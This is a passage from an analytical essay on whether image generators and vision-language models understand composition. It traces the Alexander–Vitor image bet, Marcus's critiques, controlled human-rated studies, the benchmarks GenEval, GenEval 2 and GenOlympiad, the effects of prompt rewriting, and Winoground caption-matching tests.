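Alexander had run into the same weakness while trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought this naive and said that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning that it would take human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed on five scenes, each in a specified style:

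- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, in oils
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model available and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. The essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

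The prompts are well chosen in one respect. Lipstick usually goes on people, so a model that matched words to familiar scenes would put it on the astronaut. Some of DALL-E 2's pictures did exactly that. But the scoring rule is lenient. A model that draws a scene correctly with probability $p$ passes that prompt with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 15, this comes to about a half, so a model that got each scene right only once in 15 tries would have had about an even chance of winning the bet. That success rate would have been only weak evidence against Vitor's claim that the systems lacked "an actual internal world model".

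Alexander later gave these scores.

| Date | Model | Score | What was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Parts mostly present but combined wrongly |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Everything except the cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Raven without its key, llama's tail without its bell, fox not properly held |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Raven not in stained glass, fox without lipstick |
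| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Nothing |

In September 2022, Alexander scored Imagen at 3 out of 5 and declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. But Google wouldn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it was wearing a little hat.

Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its workers grade the pictures. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, because what might have been a bell looked more like a globe and wasn't clearly on the tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, which is a good way to keep the prompt from influencing what they see. No one who saw the llama mentioned a bell on its tail, though one person saw a bell around its neck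 and another saw one hanging from its snout. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

Surge AI then had 20 workers compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's. They preferred Imagen's on three prompts and DALL-E 2's on two. Alexander's pass-or-fail scoring had put Imagen ahead three to nothing, which made a small advantage look like a large one. The workers also noticed that the cat prompt was ambiguous, since either the cat or the man could be wearing the top hat.

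The second round of official grading, in January 2024, also disappointed people. Alexander said that prediction market users had given him a 62% chance of winning during 2023, and the combined forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%. But Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that neither model had passed. He wrote that "bells on tails" and "lipstick-wearing foxes" were concepts still foreign to DALL-E 3. The pictures don't fully support that claim. In one of them, DALL-E 3 did put lipstick on the fox, and the picture failed because the astronaut wasn't exactly holding the fox. Chen also doubted how well the bet measured understanding of images.

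Graders never fully agreed. A user who posted *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model 4 out of 5 with only four pictures per prompt, while Alexander gave 3 out of 5 to Imagen 3 pictures from the same period. By June 2025 this hardly mattered, because GPT-4o had got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

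Success on the first try is far stronger evidence than the bet required. A model that got each scene right half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390* that Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's conduct, including slightly changing the terms to get round the models' limitations.

### Published prompts and new failures

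Marcus replied the day after Alexander's victory post with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. One of his reasons was data contamination. Alexander had published the five prompts in 2022, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company could have paid people to make pictures for them. A model that had learned those five scenes would pass the test without being any better at combining things in general.

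The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check this directly. But publicity doesn't seem to have been enough to get a prompt fixed. "A horse riding an astronaut" was probably the best-known failure, and three years after making it famous, Marcus tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in *Image generation*. It failed all four times. Imagen 4 also failed on the Berkeley laboratory's coloured blocks, which he had published in the same 2022 essay as the horse prompt. OpenAI, a different company, may still have fixed well-known prompts for GPT-4o, but Imagen 4's failures count against the idea that such prompts are routinely fixed.

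Alexander answered that it was trivial to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and pointed to a reader's example. Testing other prompts is the right kind of reply, but one example is too few to rule out contamination. A better test would pair each published prompt with several new ones that have the same structure and equally odd contents, then give all the pictures to graders who don't know which prompts were published. If contamination explained the success, the model would do well on the published prompts but badly on the new ones.

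Marcus believed he had already seen this pattern, since GPT-4o did well on prompts that people had discussed and less well on new ones. His main example was a row of five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o got this wrong four times in a row. But this prompt is much harder than any of the five in the bet, so we can't tell whether its novelty or its difficulty caused the failures. Another of his new prompts is evidence against the pattern, because GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

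The errors on the stage are of a different kind from the error with the horse and the astronaut. In the first picture, Marcus lists a man with two arms, a bear with two heads and a bicycle with one wheel, all of which have the wrong number of parts. He doesn't list any mistake about the child carrying the donkey, although that reverses a familiar scene much as a horse riding an astronaut does. If GPT-4o got that part right, his example is evidence of progress on the original problem as well as of failure on another.

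Long prompts can also fail often even when a model is fairly good at each part. The stage prompt has about seven requirements, counting the left-to-right order as one. A model that met each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole picture right only 21% of the time. The chance that it would fail on four attempts in a row is 39%.

Marcus also argued that success on some prompts doesn't imply overall mastery. He is right, but neither does failure on some prompts imply a general lack of it. He found half a dozen clear counterexamples in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His prediction concerns how quickly a determined critic can break a system, which is reasonable to measure if we want a reliable one. To measure this, he would need to record how many prompts he tried and how many of them produced counterexamples.

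Davis (2025) ran a fairer comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeating all 17 prompts from an earlier session, including those that had gone well. In 2022 he had noticed that Alexander, when checking whether a language model had improved, retested only the questions that the older version got wrong, and so "couldn't detect backsliding". Retesting only failures can also make a system look better when nothing has changed, because some of the original failures will have been bad luck. Davis gave ChatGPT three tries at each prompt and described the mistake after every wrong picture. It failed on 4 of the 17 prompts in July 2025, down from 11 in November 2024.

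The successes included a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. The failures were an aeroplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, a coffee cup full of holes, a bicycle with orange pedals, and a bicycle without wheels. The wheels were eventually removed from the last one, but the chain was never right. Davis also added a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible, which failed too. The other prompts had been public for years, so the improvement might partly reflect contamination. The one new prompt can't settle whether it does, because Davis wrote it to follow up on a failure.

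### Working memory and what it leaves out

Alexander admitted that GPT-4o still had limits. He asked it for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. It couldn't get this quite right, although several of these elements came from the prompts it had just passed. Alexander suggested that the model was like a person who hears a long request once and tries to remember all of it. He compared this with multiplication, where he thought models and people often fail at about the same point, managing two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. A model that could draw part of the picture, check the prompt and then continue should do better.

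He said that he couldn't prove this, and he raised an obvious difficulty himself, that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. If he is right, errors should increase with the number of things requested, even when each is ordinary, and drawing in stages should make errors less common. The fox and the five characters fit the first prediction, but they also fit Marcus's view, since both prompts are odd as well as long.

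Losing track of details doesn't explain the failures on short prompts. "A horse riding an astronaut" contains very little to remember, and so does a request for a watch that shows 3:20, which Marcus also tried on Imagen 4. The model failed, and he noted that these systems did badly with any time other than 10:10, the usual time in advertisements. So the models probably had at least two problems in 2025: they lost track of some details in long requests, and they drew familiar pictures in place of unfamiliar ones even when the request was short.

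### The stacked picture and later systems

By April 2026 the original joke had been extended to four things. Willison (2026) posted a Twitter user's picture of a horse, an astronaut, a pelican and a bicycle in a stack. The prompt included the hint that "they all just manage to balance on top of each other", which specifies a stack but leaves its order to be worked out from the grammar. Four things can be stacked in 24 orders, so the model is unlikely to have found the right one by chance.

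This picture is much better evidence against the claim that models can't compose concepts than the one with the horse on the astronaut's shoulders, because no single word in the prompt reveals the arrangement. But it is only one picture, which people shared because it was funny, and Willison doesn't report how many attempts it took. A pelican riding a bicycle was also already a well-known test, since Willison had been using it as a benchmark.

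In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus complained about a different kind of error from the same system. He had asked for a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers, and the picture had a rear derailleur stuffed into the back wheel and a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle. In someone else's labelled picture of a bicycle, the large gear at the back was marked "rear brake". He took these errors to show that the system doesn't understand how the parts work, but admitted that the average person couldn't complete the tandem task either.

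He may well be right about the bicycle, but this criticism is different from the one in 2022. Imagen included every part of the scene but put the parts together the wrong way round. A system that lacks knowledge of what a derailleur does could still follow the grammar of the request perfectly. Of the three readings, a missing concept fits the tandem best, though it fitted the astronaut worst.

Some of the newest systems draw by writing code. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, reports that the leading language models of late 2026 do this much better than their predecessors. He asked Gemini 4 Neon for a poster about the kakapo, a rare parrot, and got a good one after several corrections. The model couldn't see its drawing in the program he was using, so he had to point out that some text didn't fit its box.

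When a model draws in code, a user can revise one part of a picture and leave the rest alone, which is close to what Alexander had hoped for. Researchers can also inspect the code. If the code for a horse riding an astronaut places the horse above the astronaut but the picture looks wrong, then the model got the arrangement right and drew it badly.

### How often, and why

A hand-picked example can prove that a model sometimes fails, which was worth knowing in 2022, when Google was advertising deep language understanding. Comparing two wordings of a prompt can show that wording matters, if each is tried often enough to rule out luck. Neither method measures how often a model fails. Imagen 4's four failures in four tries at the horse riding an astronaut are less decisive than they sound, because a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still have a 32% chance of failing all four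 times, and one that succeeded half the time would have a 6% chance.

The watch example shows how much a proper count can add. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for a picture of three identical clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and varied only how he asked for the times. Two AI systems read all 1,799 pictures without knowing which request had produced them, and a third system and Cazzaniga settled the disagreements. When he didn't ask for any particular time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

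For the 20 current models, the share of pictures with all three clocks right was as follows.

| Request | All three clocks correct |
|---|---|
| Times in digits | 34% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% |
| The same description plus a drawing of a dial | 75% |

So Marcus was right that the problem is real, and it was still common more than a year later. But current models don't fail every time. If errors on the three clocks were independent, getting all three right 34% of the time would mean getting each one right about 70% of the time.

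Comparing the requests also gives evidence about causes that a single bad watch can't. Describing the pose more explicitly fixed the astronaut picture, but Cazzaniga found no evidence that describing the clock hands worked better than giving the time in digits. Adding a drawing more than doubled the success rate, so the models can evidently draw hands in those positions, and the main problem lies elsewhere. If brittle mapping were the explanation, we'd expect some ordinary rewording to help, and the one he tried didn't.

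This isn't conclusive, because he tried only one kind of description, and people also find it hard to work out where the hands go from a verbal description. A model can also copy a dial without knowing anything about telling the time. The descriptions might fail because the model can't turn them into hand positions, or because it can but its tendency to draw 10:10 is stronger. The success rates are compatible with both explanations.

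## Controlled tests of image generators

Many of the problems with posted pictures go away if researchers choose prompts at random, keep every picture and let other people judge them. Conwell and Ullman (2022) did this in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, while DALL-E 2 was still new. They picked 15 relations that earlier research treats as basic to human thought or perception. Eight were physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to), and seven needed an agent (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering). For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife". They kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 made for each prompt. Each of 169 people looked at the pictures for ten prompts and clicked on every one that matched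 its prompt.

On average, 22% of the people who saw a picture clicked on it. The rate was 28% for relations with an agent and 17% for physical relations. "Touching" had the highest rate, 42%, and no relation was reliably above 50%. Generous judging may explain some of the advantage for relations with an agent. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) later dropped these relations because most people would accept a picture of a robot and a human holding hands as both "helping" and "hindering".

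Results also varied widely within a single relation. Agreement was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could easily draw "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman concluded that such models don't yet grasp even basic relations. They thought DALL-E 2 probably got the spoon in the cup right because it was trained on many pictures of spoons in cups. They argue that real compositionality requires a relation to work the same way whatever it relates, which is close to Evans's generality constraint.

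The patchy results are what we would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, but they don't justify the claim of "no grasp". Random pairing produces some scenes that any illustrator would find awkward, such as a box on a knife, and nobody asked people to draw them for comparison. The spoon and cup prompts aren't a minimal pair, because the preposition changes along with the order. Conwell and Ullman tested each relation against thresholds of 0%, 25% and 50%, and all 15 exceeded 0%. But a model that ignored the relation word would also exceed 0%, since a teacup and a box in the same picture are usually near each other. The 22% result shows that DALL-E 2 was very unreliable with relations, but it may still have made some weak use of them.

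### Reversals, negation and number

Fu and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the same prompts, after slightly rewording 25 of them to satisfy its content rules. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation they compared. For "on", "in" and "near", agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%.

They then took 30 prompts, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", and swapped the two nouns. Agreement fell overall, with a large drop for "on", "in" and "chasing" and almost none for "near", "touching" and "helping". "Near" and "touching" serve as controls, because swapping the nouns changes the word order but not the scene. So an unusual word order does little harm by itself, and problems arise when the new order calls for a different and often stranger scene.

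This is good evidence that DALL-E 3 tends to draw familiar scenes, but it doesn't show whether the model used the word order at all. People judged only whether each picture matched its own prompt. If they had also judged it against the reversed prompt, we'd know how many of the failures showed the reversed scene, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit, and how many matched neither prompt.

Both teams looked for a link with how common the prompts were. Fu and colleagues used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each sentence was, and found a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement. Conwell and colleagues split each of their relation prompts into two phrases, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", looked up how often each occurs in Google's collection of books, and found a correlation of 0.43. The difference is less surprising given that the first figure is for 600 single pictures and the second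 is for averages over 35 prompts, since averaging removes a lot of noise. Neither team could measure how often the scenes appeared in DALL-E 3's training pictures, which is what the hypothesis is about.

Prompts with a second relation were harder. Fu and colleagues found low agreement for most pairs of relations in prompts like "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", though prompts that used "in" twice did fairly well.

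Conwell and colleagues got a worse result for DALL-E 3, with average agreement of 45% on 35 new prompts describing physical relations. That is far above the 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts, but DALL-E 3 still did poorly on "under" and "tied to". When they asked for exact numbers of snails, potatoes and other everyday things, agreement fell from about 75% for one object to about 9% for six. In a further test with requests for up to 96 objects, DALL-E 3 consistently drew too many until the request reached about 48. Agreement was only 12% on negation prompts, which asked for a picture of "something that is not" a potato, a sheep or another named thing.

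Conwell and colleagues say the distinction between competence and performance "begins to blur" for systems like this. If a model sometimes draws the less usual arrangement, one could call it competent and attribute its failures to context. They don't think this defence works for numbers, because a model that has to see examples of every number up to some limit has, in their view, only a very large lookup table.

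### Scores in late 2026

DALL-E 3 is now an old model, and judging pictures by hand is slow, so most current figures come from automatic scoring. For years the standard test was GenEval, which has 553 simple prompts. Its scoring program finds objects with a detector and checks their colours with CLIP. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge GenEval pictures from eight image models, three per picture. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model, the program's score was within 3 points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, the program's score was 75% and the human score was 93%. With rewritten prompts, the human score was 97%, which left the test little room to measure further improvement.

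One of the program's errors closely resembles those it was supposed to detect. The image model Bagel had put a toothbrush where the prompt asked for it, but the detector labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues think this happened because, in the detector's training photographs, things in the sky tend to be birds, while toothbrushes are in bathrooms and hands. So some published "failures" of image generators were failures of the scorer to recognise an unusual scene. In another check, reported in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-scored 227 pictures that GenEval's program had marked wrong and rated 190 of them correct.

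Newer scoring programs aren't necessarily reliable. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, had four people rate how well 500 pictures matched their prompts. GenEval's scores had practically no correlation with the ratings (−0.03). Their own program's scores had a correlation of 0.22, which fell to 0.10 when they stopped rounding the average human rating.

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval with a harder test, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", come from templates filled largely at random with objects, attributes, counts from two to seven, positions and three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over"). Each prompt has 3 to 10 elements, and people counted a picture as correct only if every element was right. With rewritten prompts, the best model of late 2025 got 36% of pictures right.

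The results by prompt length help test Alexander's suggestion that models lose track of long requests. With plain prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84% of individual elements right. If its errors were independent, the chance of getting all $n$ elements in a picture right would be $0.84^n$, or slightly more. The table compares these predicted rates with what people found.

| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
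|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct pictures | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Expected if errors are independent | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

For prompts with up to six elements, small, separate errors on each element explain the results well, with no sign of a special difficulty in combining them. On longer prompts, the model does worse than separate errors predict. This may be because the elements interfere with one another, as Vatsa and colleagues argue, or because longer prompts contain more counts and relations, which are harder than objects and colours. The exact figures aren't reliable because each prompt length had only about 50 pictures.

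Image models have improved quickly since then. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a report from Nvidia, lists a GenEval 2 score of 81 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) breaks down the scores of several other models by skill.

| Model | Overall | Attributes | Counting | Position | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image 3.0 | 76 | 97 | 85 | 91 | 54 |
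| SenseNova-U1.5, prompts rewritten | 71 | 99 | 83 | 90 | 55 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 68 | 95 | 81 | 88 | 55 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59 | 97 | 74 | 84 | 47 |
| SenseNova-U1.5, plain prompts | 55 | 89 | 77 | 77 | 41 |

The current models mostly handle attributes and positions correctly, which DALL-E 2 often failed to do. Every model here scores lowest on verbs, the part of the test closest to a horse riding an astronaut. The automatic scoring is also least accurate on verbs. When Kamath and colleagues compared it with human judgement on four earlier models, people gave verbs an average score of 65, while the program gave them 31. The current models are probably better at verbs than the table suggests, but measuring how much better would require new human ratings.

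The overall score also needs some care. The program asks a vision model one question about each element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigns to the right answers:

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If a picture has ten elements, nine clearly right ($p=0.99$) and one clearly wrong ($p=0.01$), it scores 0.63, though a person would mark it wrong. So GPT Image 2's score of 81 doesn't mean that 81% of its pictures are right. The same method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 45, while people found 31% of its pictures fully correct. Small gaps between models may mean nothing, since the original Qwen-Image scores 34 in Nvidia's list and 42 in SenseNova's.

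Human ratings also suggest rapid progress. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated from 1 to 10 how well pictures matched their prompts. GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96, compared with 5.48 for GPT Image 1, the image generator in GPT-4o that won Alexander his bet.

But it is still easy to find prompts that defeat the best models. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected to be very hard, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture passes their strict test only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro had the highest pass rate of the image models, at 23.9%. GPT-Image-2.5, the successor to GPT Image 2, got 14.9%, and GPT Image 2 itself got 10.2%. These figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because the test doesn't include any.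 They do show that skill at following prompts isn't a single quantity, since Nano Banana Pro scores far below GPT Image 2 on GenEval 2 and far above it here.

### Letting another model rewrite the prompt

Several of these scores rise when a language model rewrites the prompt first. This fits the brittle mapping reading, under which better wording should help, as Neyshabur's did with the horse and the astronaut. But a sceptic can reply that the language model understood the original prompt and gave the generator an easier one.

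The sceptic is right about negation in DALL-E 3. Conwell and colleagues found 12% agreement when prompts reached the generator more or less as written, and 41% when GPT-4 rewrote them first, as it does for ordinary users. About 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted thing with something else, such as an apple in place of a potato, and Conwell and colleagues expect these to work almost every time. Another 71% still named the unwanted thing but suggested others, and the unwanted thing often remained in the pictures. The rest changed the prompts very little. A request for an apple contains no negation, so a good picture of an apple is no evidence that DALL-E 3 understands "not".

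The gains in *GenOlympiad* were larger. Hu and colleagues had two language models each rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The strict score barely changed with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for rewriting prompts, but more than doubled with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol make the pictures without GPT-Image-2.5, by writing code for a web page.

| Kind of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | With PromptEnhancer-32B | With GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol alone, in code |
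|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out an unstated answer | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Written text | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Consistency across a picture | 9.8 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Scenes against common sense | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
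| Symbols, such as circuits | 20.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All prompts | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The biggest gain was on prompts that don't state the answer, such as the dice example. A rewriter can work out that 21 sixes, a two and a three add up to 131, and ask for exactly those dice. In the first five rows, the score with GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting is within 3 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's score by itself. The rewriter's own ability seems to have set the limit, with the image generator mostly drawing what the rewritten prompt described. Both rewriters lowered the score on spatial and 3D prompts, where a description in words is a poor substitute for getting the geometry right.

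This result favours the sceptic, or at least does little to support the brittle mapping reading. But it comes from puzzles, and a model doesn't have to do sums to understand "a horse riding an astronaut". For simple prompts, the evidence favours the brittle mapping reading more.

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting the original GenEval prompts, with people judging the pictures. In one rewrite, "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave" became a short paragraph in which a glossy green bus is parked on the left and a compact purple microwave sits on the right. The original prompts already stated what to draw, so the rewriter had nothing to work out. With the rewrites, the share of correct pictures from the model Flux.1-dev rose from 73% to 95%. Flux.1-dev could evidently already draw most of these scenes, but the short prompts didn't reliably get it to do so.

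One possible cause is that newer generators are trained on long, detailed captions, so a short prompt is an unfamiliar format. That would be a clear case of an auxiliary factor. But the rewriter also made binding easier by giving the bus and the microwave their own sentences and locations, which makes their colours harder to mix up, even for a model that is bad at grammar.

On GenEval 2, the gains from rewriting depended on the model. Flux.1-dev went from 15% to 30% and Qwen-Image from 27% to 36%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Image only went from 31% to 32%. In the earlier table, rewriting raised *SenseNova-U1.5*'s score for positions from 77 to 90 and for verbs from 41 to 55, while its score for objects stayed at 98. So rewriting helped with relations and attributes but not with drawing the objects themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the models can't draw these scenes. As with the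 astronaut's shoulders, it doesn't distinguish brittle mapping from missing composition, because the rewriter may already have determined who is chasing whom.

A better experiment would control what the rewriter may add. One version could keep the original clause unchanged and add irrelevant detail about lighting and texture, while another could spell out who is where. If the irrelevant detail helps as much as the spelled-out arrangement, the problem was the prompt's format, and the generator could parse the grammar. If only the spelled-out arrangement helps, the sceptic's explanation looks better.

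Scores for whole systems are even harder to interpret. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, Nvidia's generator scores 32 on GenEval 2 by itself, 53 when Nvidia's own language models assist it and 65 when GPT-6 does. The assistants plan the picture, but they can also have the generator produce up to four versions and keep the best. If each version had a 32% chance of being right, at least one of the four would be right 79% of the time. That calculation overestimates the benefit of retrying, because some prompts fail every time, but it shows that choosing among attempts could account for much of the gain without any better understanding of the prompt.

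### Reading, linking and drawing

Tests like these can show how often a model fails and which relations give it trouble, but usually not whether the fault lies in reading the prompt, linking it to the picture or drawing, because the wrong pictures look much the same. Conwell and colleagues tried a system designed to separate these stages, in which GPT-4 turned the sentence into a plan of labelled boxes and a diffusion model filled them in. Agreement was 29%, against 45% for DALL-E 3 on the same prompts. For a blanket covering a potato, the plan had a small potato box inside a large blanket box, which the diffusion model seems to have treated as a potato on a blanket. GPT-4 may have read the sentence correctly, but boxes can't show that one thing hides another. The system also used a different diffusion model from DALL-E 3's, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the planning.

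In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five open image models for between 2 and 30 of an everyday object, changing only the number and keeping the starting noise fixed. People who didn't know the requested number then counted the objects in each picture. For each pair of pictures with different requested counts, Yue and Vance checked whether the larger request had produced more objects. If the number had no effect on a model's output, this would happen half the time.

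From two to eight objects, the larger request won in 80% to 99% of pairs. Between 12 and 25, the models differed.

| Model | Larger request gives more objects (12–25) | Exactly right (12–30) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 78% | 21% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 73% | 13% |
| SDXL | 65% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 57% | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47% | 0% |

A sensible rough estimator would be exactly right only 5% to 7% of the time in this range, so an ordinary accuracy score could hardly distinguish one from a model that ignores the number. The same method would work for the two astronaut prompts. Starting both from the same noise would show how often reversing the prompt moves the horse up.

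Yue and Vance then looked for the fault in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The text encoder seems to work, since they could recover large numbers in the right order from its output vectors. The number also affects the first steps of image generation, but it doesn't push the count in any consistent direction. Neither amplifying its effect nor training the model further on counted crowds changed this. When they instead started the model from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of objects, people found that number in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave it.

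This suggests that the failure lies in the link between text and picture, at least for large numbers in this model. The drawing stage may still contribute, because keeping 20 objects that are already in place is easier than finding room for them. The link does work for some words. When Yue and Vance paired the grid with a conflicting number word, the model kept the original count, but when they changed the word for the object, it painted the new object over the grid.

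## Tests that match captions to images

When an image generator is asked for a horse riding an astronaut and puts the astronaut on the horse, the error may come from drawing the scene rather than interpreting the prompt. A matching test removes that possibility, because the model only has to pair existing pictures with the right captions. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words (or parts of words) in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that ignores word order can't tell these two captions apart.

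The model gives a similarity score to each of the four combinations of picture and caption. An item counts towards the text score if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. It counts towards the image score if each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other picture. It counts towards the group score if it meets both conditions.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
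|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Best 2022 model on each score | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 models and variants, and none had a group score above chance. The lowest scored 1.5%, much less than random guessing would, so something must have lowered the scores. Most of the models got no items right when the two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and similar lighting. This suggests that they chose the same picture for both captions, or the same caption for both pictures. A model that does this fails every item, even if it can partly tell which caption goes with which picture.

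The human score of 85.5% is also lower than it might have been, because the raters saw only one picture and one caption at a time when judging whether they matched. For one item, all ten raters accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both pictures and both captions together.

### What else makes the items hard

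Many Winoground items require more than composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) tagged the other difficulties in all 400 items. In 38 items, the crucial detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see. The picture is unusual in 56 items, and the caption is unusual in 50, as in "the water rests below the sail" for a photograph of a boat. About a fifth of the items need complex reasoning, according to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023). One of these requires a model to read French words in the picture and know that they mean hot and cold.

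Other items don't test composition, because the swapped words belong to an idiom or a compound, as in "fishing for compliments" or "banana split". These were the only items on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. The extra difficulties make Winoground a poor measure of how often models fail at composition, but CLIP still did badly without them, on the 171 items with no tag.

Diwan and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which a model ranks all 800 captions for each picture. CLIP put the right caption in its top ten for 78% of the pictures, while an older model, LXMERT, did so for only 16%. LXMERT usually couldn't find a caption with the right things in it, so its low Winoground score is weak evidence about how it handles word order. CLIP's failure on Winoground is more informative because CLIP usually could find such a caption.

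They then tested whether rewording the captions would help, which bears on the brittle mapping reading. They automatically generated paraphrases of each caption and combined their similarity scores with the original's. CLIP's group score rose from 9.5% to 9.75%, and the other two models gained a point or less. If CLIP could match these scenes but only under certain wordings, we'd expect a larger gain. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because many of the paraphrases were poor. One turned "A human viewing a cat on a screen" into "what is it like to look at a cat on screen", and another changed the cat to a lion.

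Diwan and colleagues used the same paraphrases to investigate where the fault lies. They tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal vectors to separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of its partner. For LXMERT and a third model, UNITER, it separated them perfectly more than 80% of the time, so these two models evidently represented a difference between the captions but couldn't connect it to the pictures. The simple classifier almost always failed on CLIP, but a more flexible one beat chance by about 10 percentage points, so CLIP's text vectors may hold some of the distinction in a form that is harder to extract.

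Winoground is small, so Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a test called ARO with more than 50,000 cases. One part tests attributes, another tests relations, and two test word order. Each case pairs one picture with its true caption and either one or four altered captions. The researchers concluded that leading models often treat a caption as a bag of words. They attribute this to training that rarely penalises a model for ignoring word order, which is similar to the earlier argument about CLIP's batches.

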